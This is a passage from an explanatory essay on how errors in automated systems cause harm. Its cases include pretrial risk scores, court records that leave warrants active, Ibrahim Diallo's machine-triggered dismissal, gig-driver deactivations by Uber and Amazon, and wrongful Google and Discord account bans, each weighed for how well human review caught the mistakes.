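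The tool's defenders mostly compared it with cash bail, which keeps people in jail if they can't pay. Jeff Adachi, then San Francisco's public defender, called the PSA imperfect but "absolutely" better than cash bail. Matt Alsdorf of the Arnold foundation accused the bail industry of using tragic cases to protect its business, and one of the loudest critics in the NPR story was a bail bondsman. Rubin stressed that the score was only one document in a larger packet.

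They can also point to APPR's *PSA Research*, which argues that the tool deserves confidence when officials combine it with their own judgement, because many validation studies comparing scores with what people later did have had consistent results. In San Francisco, Skog and Lacoe rated the tool's predictions fair to good, but found that the score for missing court and the violence flag predicted differently by race, and the new-arrest score differently by sex.

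Validation studies measure how well scores predict outcomes across thousands of people, so a tool can do well in one even if someone has misread a particular defendant's record. Alex Bastian, a spokesman for San Francisco's district attorney, preferred risk assessment to cash bail but told NPR that his office believed staff had got the calculations wrong "on many occasions". He didn't say how many, but an audit comparing each answer on a random sample of forms with the original court records would have provided an estimate.

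### Release without a judge in Kentucky

Under an order of the state's Supreme Court, Kentucky lets court staff release some arrested people without asking a judge. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* describes the current rules. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a pretrial specialist must run a criminal background check and a risk assessment, and offer the person an optional interview. The specialist can release people with a low or moderate risk level if they are charged only with misdemeanours that involve neither violence nor sex, or with some Class D felonies, the least serious kind of felony in the state. Everyone else's case goes to a judge.

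A person takes part in every release, but their job is to apply the criteria. If the background check misses a conviction and the risk level is moderate instead of high, no judge will read the record and question the gap. The opposite error has a milder effect on the process. Someone whose file wrongly includes another person's conviction loses the quick release and has to wait for a judge, who can still order their release.

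The judge will see the same wrong conviction and may believe it. But it makes sense to give the automatic route only the power to release, because then no formula alone can keep anybody in jail past the first day. The list of permitted charges limits the harm a wrong release is likely to do.

The court's description includes no error rates. A validation study wouldn't provide them either, for the same reason the San Francisco study doesn't. To measure how often the programme releases or holds the wrong people by its own criteria, someone would have to check its inputs against the original records and follow up both the people who qualified and those who didn't.

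### Charges that don't hold up

A list of permitted or forbidden charges gives great weight to the charges police record at the jail. San Francisco increased that weight after French's death. Skog and Lacoe note that in September 2017 the city added possession of a firearm by a prohibited person to the charges that automatically lead to "Release Not Recommended". Under this rule, the mistake about Mims's jail sentence would probably not have mattered, because his gun charge would have settled the recommendation. But the rule also makes a wrong gun charge more harmful to other defendants.

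Lawyers call it overbooking when an officer books someone on more serious charges than the facts warrant. Lum and colleagues report that officers in San Francisco have wide discretion over booking charges and that almost nobody reviews how they use it. An officer who finds one illegal gun could book the person for three. The district attorney is supposed to throw out inflated charges, but that decision takes about 48 hours, and staff complete the PSA within 24. Waiting for the prosecutor would avoid some errors but would keep everybody in jail longer, including the low-risk people the tool is meant to help release quickly.

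To measure the effect, the researchers collected the forms that San Francisco's public defenders had saved for their clients between mid-2016 and mid-2017, and matched 1,916 of them with court records. They wrote a program that applied the city's rules to the booking charges, and it reproduced the recommendation on the form in 97.4% of cases. They then ran it on the same people using only the charges that had ended in a conviction. The results below cover the 88.3% of cases in which the courts had resolved every charge.

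| Share of cases with | Using booking charges | Using conviction charges |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic "Release Not Recommended" | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| A charge or flag that raises the recommendation one level | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| A violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |

In 27.4% of cases, or roughly 460, the booking charges produced a stricter recommendation than the conviction charges would have. In 20.9% of cases, an automatic exclusion applied only because of charges that didn't end in conviction. These cases made up about seven in ten of all automatic exclusions.

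Black defendants received such unsupported exclusions more often than others (24.5% against 18.1%), but the share with a stricter final recommendation was almost the same in both groups (27.2% and 27.5%). The shares were similar because more of the Black defendants had scores that already put them at or near the strictest level, and a false charge can't raise a recommendation that is already at the top. In a county with a more lenient grid, the same charges could produce a racial gap in the recommendations.

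The 27.4% is an imperfect measure of error because a charge that ends without a conviction may still have been reasonable. Some people did what the police alleged, but the prosecution couldn't prove it. Others pleaded guilty in a second case under a deal that covered both, which makes the first charge look baseless. When the researchers excluded cases resolved by such deals, their figures fell, but the pattern stayed the same.

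The study also has a bias in the opposite direction. Several studies that Lum and colleagues cite found that people jailed before trial plead guilty to charges they would otherwise not have been convicted of. An inflated charge can lead to a stricter recommendation, which can lead to detention and then to a guilty plea. The plea then appears to confirm the charge, much as the missed rent appeared to confirm that Ruth Cole was a fraud. The study therefore counts the inflated charge as correct.

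The researchers didn't examine what judges did with the stricter recommendations, so it's unknown how many of the 460 cases led to jail. Their method also didn't test for errors like the one on Mims's form, because the program used each person's two risk scores as recorded and changed only the charges.

Some of these problems can be fixed. Under APPR's 2022 manual, staff are supposed to update the assessment if a charge changes from violent to non-violent or the reverse. Arnold Ventures has also removed "Release Not Recommended" from the standard grid, though San Francisco was still using its older version in 2021. But when an update follows the prosecutor's review, the person has already spent about two days in jail.

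### Warrants that stay active after the court has finished with them

In another group of cases, the judge decided correctly, but the record that reached the police or the jail was wrong or late. The software in these cases stores court records and passes them on, without calculating risk scores or using machine learning. Officers still make the arrests and jail staff still release people, but they act on a status flag.

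A warrant is meant to lead to one arrest. Once police serve it or a judge recalls it, its entry must change from active to inactive in every system that officers consult. If one system still lists it as active, the next officer who looks up the name sees what appears to be a court's instruction to arrest that person. Similarly, a jail holds people until it is told to release them, so if notice that someone has posted bond never arrives, that person stays in jail.

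In 2016, the courts in Alameda County, California, switched to Odyssey, a case-management system from the Texas company Tyler Technologies. Public defenders there then found dozens of cases in which the authorities had wrongly arrested people, kept them in jail when they should have been free, or wrongly told them to register as sex offenders, according to a June 2026 report in The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet. Communication between the criminal court and the jail in Merced, California, had already broken down in 2011 after a switch to the same system.

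North Carolina bought its own version, eCourts, from Tyler under a ten-year, $100 million contract and introduced it in four counties in February 2023. Kevin Spruill of Raleigh says that officers arrested him three times that year on one warrant, which the police had already served. In *The Company That Built eCourts Will Pay North Carolinians for Problems* (Hewlett, 2026), he describes needing hours each time to convince them that the system was wrong. The human check worked in the narrow sense that he was released each time, but the warrant stayed in the system for the next officer to find.

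Timia Chaplin, one of the first two people to sue, alleged that police rearrested her on charges a court had dismissed nearly a month before. Other plaintiffs said they waited in jail for days or weeks after posting bond or meeting the conditions of their release. Their *Complaint* (2023) argued that Tyler's earlier projects had made such harm foreseeable, and that the defendants went ahead without any failsafe.

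The state's court administration responded in 2023 that it had "not substantiated" any claim that the new system caused a wrongful arrest or detention, the UNC School of Government noted at the time. Officials later called the problems normal for such a large transition. Tyler told the court that its product "works as designed", in the words of a 2025 headline listed in Law360's *Chaplin et al v. Rowe et al*.

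That defence may be true, but a program that works as designed will still hold people too long if the design lets a county go live before the jail reliably receives the court's orders. Clerks may equally have entered data late, or a sheriff's office may have failed to act on what it received, and then the fault would lie partly outside the software. According to Carolina Journal's *Judge allows eCourts lawsuit to proceed against vendor, Mecklenburg sheriff*, a federal judge saw enough in both theories to let the claims continue against Tyler and the Mecklenburg County sheriff, but dropped the Wake County sheriff from the case. The Assembly reported that his order also mentioned Lubbock County, Texas, where officials had admitted that switching to Odyssey kept people in jail longer than necessary.

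*The eCourts Legal Saga May Be Over* (Hewlett, 2026) reported that Tyler settled the case against it in September 2026, subject to a judge's approval. By late October the plan was for Tyler to set up a fund for people wrongly arrested or detained, potentially hundreds. Tyler admits no wrongdoing and had maintained in June that the claims had no merit. The claims against the Mecklenburg sheriff were still pending that month. People jailed in Shelby County, Tennessee, had earlier sued county officials and Tyler over Odyssey, and that suit settled for nearly $5 million.

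The settlements left no verdict on the cause, so the evidence from North Carolina is mainly individual accounts, many from people with a stake in the lawsuit. The accounts are believable partly because lawyers in several states described the same failure after the same kind of switch, but they don't show what share of warrants or release orders went wrong.

### When the error comes to light

Money from the fund may cover lost wages or a lawyer's bill, but it can't return the hours Spruill spent arguing with officers or the time others spent in jail after posting bond. A hearing beforehand, which American due process often requires, protects people only if someone checks the record containing the error. Chaplin's charges, for example, had already gone before a judge, who dismissed them.

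A man arrested on an old warrant at least knows right away that something has gone wrong, and he has every reason to say so. But the people he tells see an active warrant on the screen.

When an error wrongly frees someone, there is no such witness to report it. Mims had no reason to report that his score was too low, even if he knew how the tool worked, and French had no way of learning that the form existed. If Mims had turned up for his next hearing without committing a crime, the mistake would probably still be undiscovered, as other errors from that year may be. Errors found this way are found only after someone has been harmed, and in this case neither a corrected form nor a murder conviction could undo French's death.

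Wrongful detention based on an inflated score is even harder to detect. Nobody can observe whether a jailed person would have come to court if released, so Skog and Lacoe could test the tool only on people whom judges had released. Even the detained person may not know that a wrong answer on a form, or a charge that prosecutors later dropped, changed the recommendation. A county that learns from its known mistakes will therefore learn mainly from releases that ended in a crime, and will be inclined to respond as San Francisco did, by adding to the list of charges that keep people in jail.

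## How can an employee be dismissed when no one decided to dismiss them?

In the North Carolina cases, a judge had made a decision, but the record wasn't updated to reflect it. An employer's software can also dismiss someone without anyone deciding to, because it treats a missing entry as an instruction. This happened to Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer in Los Angeles, in March 2017. His account comes from *The Machine Fired Me*, a blog post he published the following year. He didn't name the employer, so there is no company account to compare with his.

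### From a missing renewal to a security escort

Diallo joined his employer during the transition after a much larger company bought it. His manager was supposed to move him into the new personnel system and renew his contract there. But the company laid the manager off, then kept him on as a contractor working from home during the transition. The manager never entered the renewal. Diallo imagines his manager was too shocked and frustrated to do much work after the layoff. The manager was best placed to know the entry was missing, and Diallo's next manager had no obvious reason to look for it.

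Diallo was eight months into a three-year contract when the end date in the system arrived. He told the Australian broadcaster ABC, in *A robot didn't take Ibrahim's job, but it did fire him* (2018), that the system "didn't ask for anybody's opinion or confirmation". It marked him as terminated and sent hundreds of emails with instructions to shut off parts of his access. The BBC's *The man who was fired by a machine* (2018) quotes him as saying that "each order completion triggers another order". For example, once the order to disable his key card had gone through, security got an email identifying him as a recently dismissed employee. The software seems to have followed written rules, as nothing in his description suggests machine learning, and people carried out some of its orders.

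iTWire's *Sacked by AI, tech worker found humans could do nothing* gives the fullest day-by-day account. The recruiter who had found Diallo the job was the first to notice anything. She phoned at seven in the morning because she had received an email about him that she took for a mistake. She could only ask her own manager about it, and Diallo's manager gave no sign that anything was wrong.

The next day his card failed at the parking gate, and a guard let him in. His cards had failed before, so his manager promised to order a new one. Then he lost access to Jira, the program his team used to track its work, and a colleague saw the word "Inactive" beside his name there. His manager tried to restore the account but couldn't, so she opened a ticket with the support team. By then the recruiter had heard that his job was over. His manager knew that he still worked for her, but she couldn't access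 the record that listed him as no longer employed.

On 10 March the gate supervisor couldn't print him a temporary pass, because his name came up in red. Diallo went to the director, who emailed the support supervisor and learned that the company had terminated him as of 1 March. The director told him not to worry and to keep coming in. She had the authority to employ him but apparently no way to change his status, and the support supervisor was reading the same wrong record as everyone else. If the system really set that status on 1 March, about a week went by before anything visibly failed. A single email asking his manager to confirm the departure could have ended the matter in that week. (The date may also have been backdated to match the old contract.)

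Soon afterwards (the next day in some retellings, a few days later in ABC's), he was locked out of everything except his Linux computer. After lunch two security guards arrived with an emailed order to escort him out, which they had no reason to doubt. The director and the manager were both there and did have reason to doubt it, but Diallo supposes that they read the emails and agreed. It's unclear from his account whether they lacked the power to send the guards away or assumed that an official order must have a good reason behind it, which would be a form of automation bias.

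Diallo spent the next three weeks at home without pay, copied into emails as his case went to more and more senior people. They all knew he was out of work, but it took them the three weeks to find out why. He told ABC that even after they found out, they let the system finish firing him "and then hired me as a new employee", with a new key card and new bank forms.

According to Diallo, his company had no way to re-enable a disabled card. His lost wages could have been repaid, but the BBC reports that he lost three weeks' pay, and none of the retellings mentions back pay. His standing with his colleagues was harder to repair, because they had watched guards walk him out and he felt that they didn't believe the explanation. He soon took another job.

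The lack of a human decision may not matter much legally. Darren Gardner, a Sydney employment lawyer, told ABC that a company that relies on an automated process to fire someone has still made the decision. He said Diallo would have had grounds for an unfair dismissal claim in Australia.

### A stop button or a smarter system?

Diallo concluded that people need a way to take over when a machine makes a mistake, and told ABC that every automated system should have a big red button marked "stop". The Conversation's *This man was fired by a computer* argues instead that the problem was too little AI. It describes the software as old-fashioned and badly designed, and proposes replacing it with a system that combines the personnel handbook's rules with patterns learned from past cases. Such a system could revise its conclusion as evidence came in, rather than going straight from an expired date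 to a dismissal.

There was certainly evidence that a better system could have used. Diallo was coming to work and completing tasks, he had a current manager, and nobody had recorded a resignation or a complaint. Software that compared those facts with the contract date could have detected the mismatch. But it would have needed access to all of them, and the new system lacked the renewed contract, the one fact that would have settled the question. The model that Chen and colleagues tested also rarely repaired hidden faults when it had nothing reliable to compare with.

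Once the first orders had gone out, Diallo stopped logging in, his card stopped registering at doors, and security had a report about him. A system that used these events as evidence might have rated his departure as more likely, even though its own orders had caused them all.

The stop button would not have prevented the first lockouts, because nobody knew there was a process to stop, and it would not have reopened accounts that were already closed. It would also have been little use to the managers until they investigated and learned that the emails came from an automated system. But if the emails had named the process and given the director a way to halt it, she could have done so by 10 March, before the escort and probably before most of the unpaid weeks.

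The simplest fix, which needs neither idea, is a human checkpoint like the one imagined for Anna, with the current manager deciding. It would have stopped the process before any harm. The article in The Conversation comes close to this when it concedes that an AI would probably be no better at communicating its decisions, and that human contact is essential when someone loses a job. The concern there is kindness, but in this case contact would also have exposed the error.

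### When the employer is an app

Diallo had two managers who knew him and wanted him back, but people who drive or deliver through an app often have nobody like that. The company ends the relationship by deactivating the worker's account, which cuts off the work and the income at once.

A document check can trigger this. Uber told ABC7 Chicago (*Uber deactivation blunder*) that one driver's paper provisional licence had been "mistakenly flagged as fraudulent". The company apologised and let her back on the platform. Lori Simmons of the Chicago Gig Alliance, which represents drivers, said her group sees the problem most often with insurance cards. She added that many drivers need their earnings for rent the next day or even the same day. A correction the next day can therefore come too late for them.

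Workers can also lose their accounts because of performance scores. In 2021 Bloomberg reported on contractors who delivered parcels for Amazon Flex and said algorithms had dismissed them unfairly. Slashdot's *Fired by Bot at Amazon*, which reproduces the opening of Bloomberg's story, describes Stephen Normandin, a 63-year-old army veteran who had delivered in Phoenix for almost four years when he learned from an automated email that he had been dismissed. He said Amazon had punished him for things he couldn't control, such as locked apartment complexes. Screenshot's *Amazon is now using algorithms to fire Flex delivery drivers* describes another driver who found a gate closed, couldn't reach residents by phone, and then couldn't open an Amazon parcel locker. His rating dropped, and he lost the job after six weeks of trying to raise it.

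If these accounts are right, the data correctly showed that the parcels were not delivered, and the error was counting the failures against the driver. This error is hard to contest because checking the delivery record would only confirm that the deliveries failed. The late rent in Ruth Cole's credit file was likewise accurate but misleading about the cause. A poor score can also reduce a worker's earnings before their account is closed. Human Rights Watch found that platforms' algorithms often regulate how many jobs workers are offered, and how profitable those jobs are, based on their performance metrics.

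Screenshot reports that disputing a termination cost Flex drivers $200. Ryan Cope, who lost his account in 2019, didn't think it was worth it: "It's you against the machine, so you don't even try." In Giant Freakin Robot's *How Amazon Is Using Algorithms To Fire People*, Amazon spokeswoman Kate Kudrna says that such complaints don't represent most Flex drivers, that the company has invested heavily in showing drivers their standing, and that it investigates every appeal. Her statement includes no figures on wrongful dismissals, and the drivers' stories can't establish how common they were.

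### What Uber's reviewers did

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments on claims by drivers from London against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. According to TaxiPoint, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to dismiss them, six wanted personal data from Uber, and three wanted data from Ola.

Uber had told each of the four that it had closed their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only the third plaintiff received any details of the alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* gives the company's defence, which was that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts besides the software's output, and the two had to agree. A lower court had accepted in 2021 that this counted as human intervention,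 as WageIndicator's *March 2021* records.

The appeal court overturned that finding for three of the four drivers. In the translation used by the barrister Turner (2023), it held that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber hadn't explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no sign that anyone had given these drivers a chance to reply. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked from Kraków. The court had no example of the team contacting a driver after a temporary block and basing its decision on that conversation, and no figure for how often this happened. The remaining driver, the third plaintiff, lost because Uber had interviewed him personally before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible.

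The ruling is narrower than campaigners' and lawyers' term for the case, "robo-firing", might suggest. Uber failed to prove that its reviewers made a difference for three people. Someone may still have read their files, and the court wasn't asked to decide whether the drivers had committed fraud. But it was sensible to look for an interview, because two reviewers who see the same alert aren't independent checks, and a driver can tell them something that isn't in the file, such as why a trip took a strange route.

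*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the three judgments, reports that the court also required Uber and Ola to disclose the factors behind a decision and the weight of each, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. This included Ola's fraud probability score, which estimated how likely a driver was to be cheating. The companies objected that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but the court found that this couldn't justify withholding everything.

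However, the court limited this right to fully automated decisions with serious effects, so the driver who got an interview didn't get the explanation. Metikoš criticises that limit because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person takes the final decision. Austria's data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds a real but modest human review may have to give its drivers less information.

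The drivers didn't get their explanations immediately after winning, either. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber still hadn't complied with the judgment, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. Uber responded that the court had confirmed that its "human teams" carried out the review, as quoted in *Uber slow on algo transparency* (2023). That may be true, but the appeal had depended on whether the people involved could and did change the outcome.

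In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations in Europe between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

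Uber disputes part of this and says it will appeal. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the fraud suspensions came after Uber's systems flagged drivers for, as one example, taking a needless detour to raise the fare. Uber says that these suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes the fraud suspensions, which could cost a driver several days' income even if Uber lifted them all.

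### How often drivers get their accounts back

The two main figures on appeals in New York City seem to contradict each other. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) describes a report by the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, a civil rights group. The group analysed 341 surveys that the New York Taxi Workers Alliance had collected from deactivated drivers. About 70% of the drivers deactivated by Uber, and 76% of those deactivated by Lyft, said they got no warning. Of 154 Uber drivers who appealed, 95% were still locked out.

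The Independent Drivers Guild, which helps drivers appeal and gets part of its funding from Uber, responded that it had won reinstatement for more than 4,000 drivers in the previous year, or 90% of the cases it opened. Its president suggested that the survey's organisers had been victims of some kind of fraud.

Both figures could be accurate, because they describe different groups of drivers. Suppose 1,000 drivers appeal and 900 are soon back at work. A workers' organisation later surveys deactivated drivers and reaches 50 of the 100 who are still locked out, but only 3 of the 900 who returned. It would report that 94% of appeals failed. These numbers are invented, but the Alliance was surveying deactivated drivers and campaigning on their behalf, so it probably did reach a larger share of those with unresolved cases.

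The Guild's figure has the opposite problem. The appeals panel it developed with Uber doesn't take drivers accused of crimes such as theft or assault, who may be the hardest to reinstate. The Guild's total also looks too large to consist mainly of permanent deactivations. Uber says it permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025. Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* puts that at about 1,500 people, or some 3,000 a year. If 4,000 reinstatements were 90% of the Guild's cases, it handled over 4,400. The two figures cover different years, and Uber may leave out drivers who won their appeals. Still, many of the Guild's cases were probably temporary blocks, which are likely easier to reverse than a finding of fraud.

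The companies reject the survey. Uber says it restricts accounts only as a last resort, and that the permanent cases were largely due to fraud and safety incidents. Lyft says the findings don't represent its drivers, and that a second member of its safety team reviews the evidence when a driver asks. Lyft's investigators contact witnesses and check messages and route data, according to Work-Bites. City officials complained at a hearing that Lyft hadn't been forthcoming about the standards it applies in those reviews.

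Evidence from elsewhere in the United States is no stronger. ACRE's *Driven Out By AI*, based on an advocacy group's survey of 727 drivers deactivated in the past five years, calls the appeals process broken. Wallace (2026), in *Rideshare Drivers United Sues Uber*, reports that a group representing about 20,000 app workers sued Uber in San Francisco in April 2026, alleging that it doesn't provide the appeals process California law requires. Local laws on deactivation have also been challenged in court. *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026) announced that Seattle's law had survived an appeal in March. Stephens (2026), in *Ride-hailing platforms block NYC’s new driver deactivation protections*, reported in July that Uber and Lyft had blocked New York City's.

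A random sample of all deactivations, drawn from the companies' own records, would give a much better estimate of the reversal rate, but that rate would still differ from the error rate. A company can reject an appeal from an honest driver who has no proof, or reinstate a dishonest one because the evidence is thin, and some drivers, like Cope, never appeal. To estimate how many deactivations were wrong, independent reviewers would have to re-examine the sampled cases, including those nobody appealed, and hear from the drivers. They would also need to record how many days each driver was locked out, because a reversal after two days and one after two months count the same in the reversal rate.

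## How does one automated flag close a whole set of online accounts?

Someone who loses a Google account can lose their email, photos, phone number, payments and access to other companies' sites on the same day, because one login opens all of them. The flag that closes the account often comes from software that looks for forbidden images or signs that someone has stolen the account.

### How the software finds violations

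Platforms use hash matching to find known images of child sexual abuse. A program turns each uploaded image into a short code, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that people have already identified as abuse. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing one pixel changes the whole code, so an offender could avoid detection by saving the picture at a slightly lower quality. Perceptual hashing, the method behind the widely used tool PhotoDNA, gives similar images similar codes. A reader replying to donn's forum post *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts* (2026) explains that this lets the program recognise a compressed copy, but it may also match innocent pictures. Someone has to decide how similar two codes must be to count as a match, much as Ruth Cole's bank settled on 0.80 for names and birth dates.

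Even a correct match can get an innocent person banned. Another reader in the same discussion recalls the chat platform Discord banning people for sharing a harmless-looking picture that was a single frame from an illegal video.

Hash matching can't recognise an image that nobody has catalogued yet, so Google also uses machine learning to look for new ones. Google promises in its help pages that staff review all newly identified material before the company acts on it. It doesn't promise this for matches with known images, presumably because someone has already judged the original. But reviewers can't tell from a photo alone why it was taken, and one taken for a doctor can look much like one taken by an abuser.

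The evidence for a stolen account is less direct. A thief typically uses an account in ways its owner doesn't, so the software looks for unusual activity. But an owner's activity also looks unusual when they travel, buy a new phone or come back after a long absence.

### What one login opens

When Google disables an entire account, the owner can't sign in to any Google service or use "Sign in with Google" on other companies' sites, according to Google's *Your account is disabled*. For some violations, Google blocks only the service involved. Many websites send password resets and sign-in codes by email, so losing the mailbox can also lock the owner out of accounts that never used "Sign in with Google".

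In early 2026 the technology site PiunikaWeb relayed the story of a freelancer who had backed up 6,000 photos of a niece and nephews to a second Google account. Google disabled the freelancer's six-year-old account, which cut off access to two sites for finding work, a payment service, web hosting and the home security cameras. Google restored the account within 24 hours of a second appeal. The story rests on the freelancer's own post, and Google has not confirmed it.

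Ruth Cole's false flag harmed her as it passed from one company to the next, with each keeping its own copy. Google's services all depend on the same account status, so one entry can close them all, and removing it can reopen them. The freelancer lost access to security cameras that had not been flagged, because there was no way to sign in.

A locked-out owner may also be unable to take their data elsewhere. Google sometimes refuses a download after a hijacking or a finding of child abuse material. Refusing after a hijacking makes sense because the person asking for the data could be the hijacker, but it can also keep the real owner from their files if the software mistakes them for the hijacker.

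### How Discord's pause became a ban

In July 2026 Discord, which has more than 200 million monthly users, admitted that it had wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts. Its software had matched harmless uploads with known harmful material. The harmless uploads included grids, spreadsheets, chessboards and game images, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026). *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) describes one user who reported a permanent suspension for child sexual abuse material after posting a Minecraft screenshot.

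Discord had expected some false matches. In the statement that donn copied to the forum, the company explained that staff review flagged images for this reason, and that the account should only lose the ability to upload while they do so. A bug changed the process at two points:

| Event | What Discord intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Software matches an image with known harmful material | Uploads pause | The account is banned |
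| Staff find the image harmless | The pause ends | The ban stays |

The intended design was sensible. A pause on uploads is reversible, the person can tell friends to expect pictures tomorrow, and human review was meant to catch mistakes. But a bug cut the link between the reviewers' decision and the ban, so even correct decisions had no effect on it. Something similar happened to Kevin Spruill in North Carolina, where officers repeatedly agreed to release him but the warrant stayed active.

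Press reports differ on whether anyone reviewed the images. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) calls it hard to imagine that a person decided a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban. Discord's statement doesn't claim that anyone made that decision. The software imposed the ban, and staff then reviewed and cleared the accounts.

Discord says the bug affected about 8,200 accounts between May and the start of July, and 200 more over a single weekend. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, as putting the larger figure at about 8,000, which may be rounding. Vishnevskiy said the weekend's bans involved grid-like images and the earlier bans involved other harmless pictures.

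That weekend was probably not unusually bad. If the bug appeared on 1 May, Discord wrongly banned an average of about 130 accounts a day, or 260 in a weekend, and a later start would make the average higher. But the latest victims had posted chessboards and Minecraft inventories, so they could compare notes and work out that grids were the problem. Someone banned in May over an ordinary picture had no such clue and may have waited two months.

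Discord itself could have noticed the bug sooner. Two of its own records contradicted each other whenever an account that staff had cleared remained banned. A daily search for such accounts would probably have exposed the bug in its first week, without anyone having to review the images again.

Users blamed AI. Dellinger notes that the company seemed to avoid that word in its explanation, although it has previously described using machine learning against abuse images. The statement mentions only "similarity matching", which could mean perceptual hashing, a learned model or both. The matching caused only the false flags, which an ordinary programming error then turned into lasting bans.

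Discord says it has unbanned everyone the bug affected. Windows Central reports that a community note on Discord's X post, a correction added by the site's users, disputes this. The article doesn't give the number of accounts, if any, that are still closed.

### Photos for a doctor

On a Friday night in February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and painful. He took photos with his Android phone to track the problem, and a nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment the next morning. *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), a syndicated New York Times story, calls him only Mark. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cleared up the infection.

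The phone had also backed up the photos to Google. Two days after Mark took them, Google locked his account over what it called "a severe violation" of its policies that might be illegal. According to 9to5Google's *Google locked parent's account over medical photos of their child*, Google's machine-learning tool for detecting new abuse images had flagged them. Google then reported Mark to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house that passes such reports to the police. US law requires companies to report this material when they find it.

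Mark had once worked as an engineer on another large company's tool for removing videos. He knew that such systems often include a human reviewer and assumed the matter would end as soon as his case reached one, according to the New York Times text in the AI Incident Database. But human moderators had already judged that the images broke Google's rules, the reporter Kashmir Hill wrote in a later article quoted in *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*.

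The account held Mark's email, contacts and photos. It also controlled his phone number, because he used Google's mobile service, Google Fi. Several of these losses made it harder to repair the others:

- Without the phone number, he missed the police when they tried to tell him that they had found no crime. The number in their file was the one Google had cut off.
- Without the number or the mailbox, he had neither of the places where websites usually send a code to someone who can't sign in.
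- Without the account itself, he had no way to retrieve its contents, and Google wouldn't help him get any of them back.

Mark eventually obtained the police finding and sent it to Google, which still refused to reinstate him. He considered suing, but the estimated cost of $7,000 put him off. The digital rights group EFF says that Google's staff had looked through his whole collection of photos of family and friends. It also describes a second father, whom Houston police cleared after a similar accusation.

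Google stood by both decisions. It told The Verge that its child-safety team consults paediatricians to recognise when someone may be seeking medical advice. The police had to establish whether Mark had committed a crime, while Google could apply its own stricter rule about what people may store. But the medical explanation, which the police accepted, is relevant to Google's rule too, because the rule is hardly meant to exclude a photo that a nurse requested.

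The police inquiry had therefore produced a correction, but that correction had no effect on the account, even though Google's report had set off the inquiry more or less automatically. Google went on to delete both fathers' accounts, which turned a lock it could have reversed into a permanent loss of whatever they hadn't saved elsewhere. Hill later said that neither man got his account back, although one recovered some data from the copy that had gone to the police.

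In another case, a mother in Colorado recovered her account after four months, once the New York Times had raised her case with Google. Google should already have deleted her data by then, according to its stated schedule. The delay in deleting her files may have saved them, but users in her position could not have counted on it.

### A disabled account and a frozen payment

In late November 2026, the programmer Noah Dunnagan wanted to try Antigravity, Google's AI coding app. The app required an identity check, and Google disabled his account while he was trying to complete it. On 28 November he posted a screenshot, which millions of people saw. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that Google restored the account within a day.

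In its notice to Dunnagan, Google suggested that a bot might have created the account and that someone had used it alongside others to break the rules. Faisal (2026), in *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*, adds that the notice gave a date in October 2027 from which Google would consider deleting the account. Dunnagan attributed the lockout to activating a trial after leaving the account unused for a long time. It was a secondary account, so the lockout did him little harm.

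People often return to an old account to try a new product, as the owner did here. But a thief who has bought a batch of neglected accounts might do the same, and that sequence of events doesn't distinguish the two. The identity check could have told them apart if the account had stayed open long enough for the owner to finish it.

Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and denied any link to his use of AI. It attributed the error to automated systems that look for hijacking or abuse, and likened them to a bank's fraud monitoring. It promised to let more users lift a suspension themselves by text message, starting on 1 December, and to review its systems to reduce false positives. It said people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity normally get a warning and then lose only that service.

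Text messages should help people like Dunnagan, whose only problem is proving who they are. They would not have helped Mark, because Google knew the account was his and he had lost his phone number along with it.

The developer Ed Andersen described a different case the same weekend. He said Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken at a FamilyMart shop with his Android phone. The freeze, he said, stopped his AdSense, the Google service that pays people for showing advertisements, and that in turn suspended his channel from the YouTube Partner Program, which lets video makers earn money. Sharma points out that Andersen didn't report losing his whole Google account, a distinction that disappeared as the post spread.

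Andersen argued that Google should block individual services when there is a problem, rather than entire accounts. In his own case, Google apparently did block a single service, but the effects still spread, because advertising income depends on a working payments account and the partner programme depends on advertising income. Blocking one service protects the others only if they can run without it. YouTube could, for example, have kept recording Andersen's earnings and held the money until someone had looked at the freeze.

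A Google DeepMind employee contacted Andersen directly, but Sharma reports no explanation for the freeze, so we have only Andersen's version of why it happened. Dunnagan also got the same employee's attention. Sharma notes that most people in their position have only the appeal form, so the speed with which Dunnagan's case was resolved is weak evidence of how long an ordinary false positive lasts.

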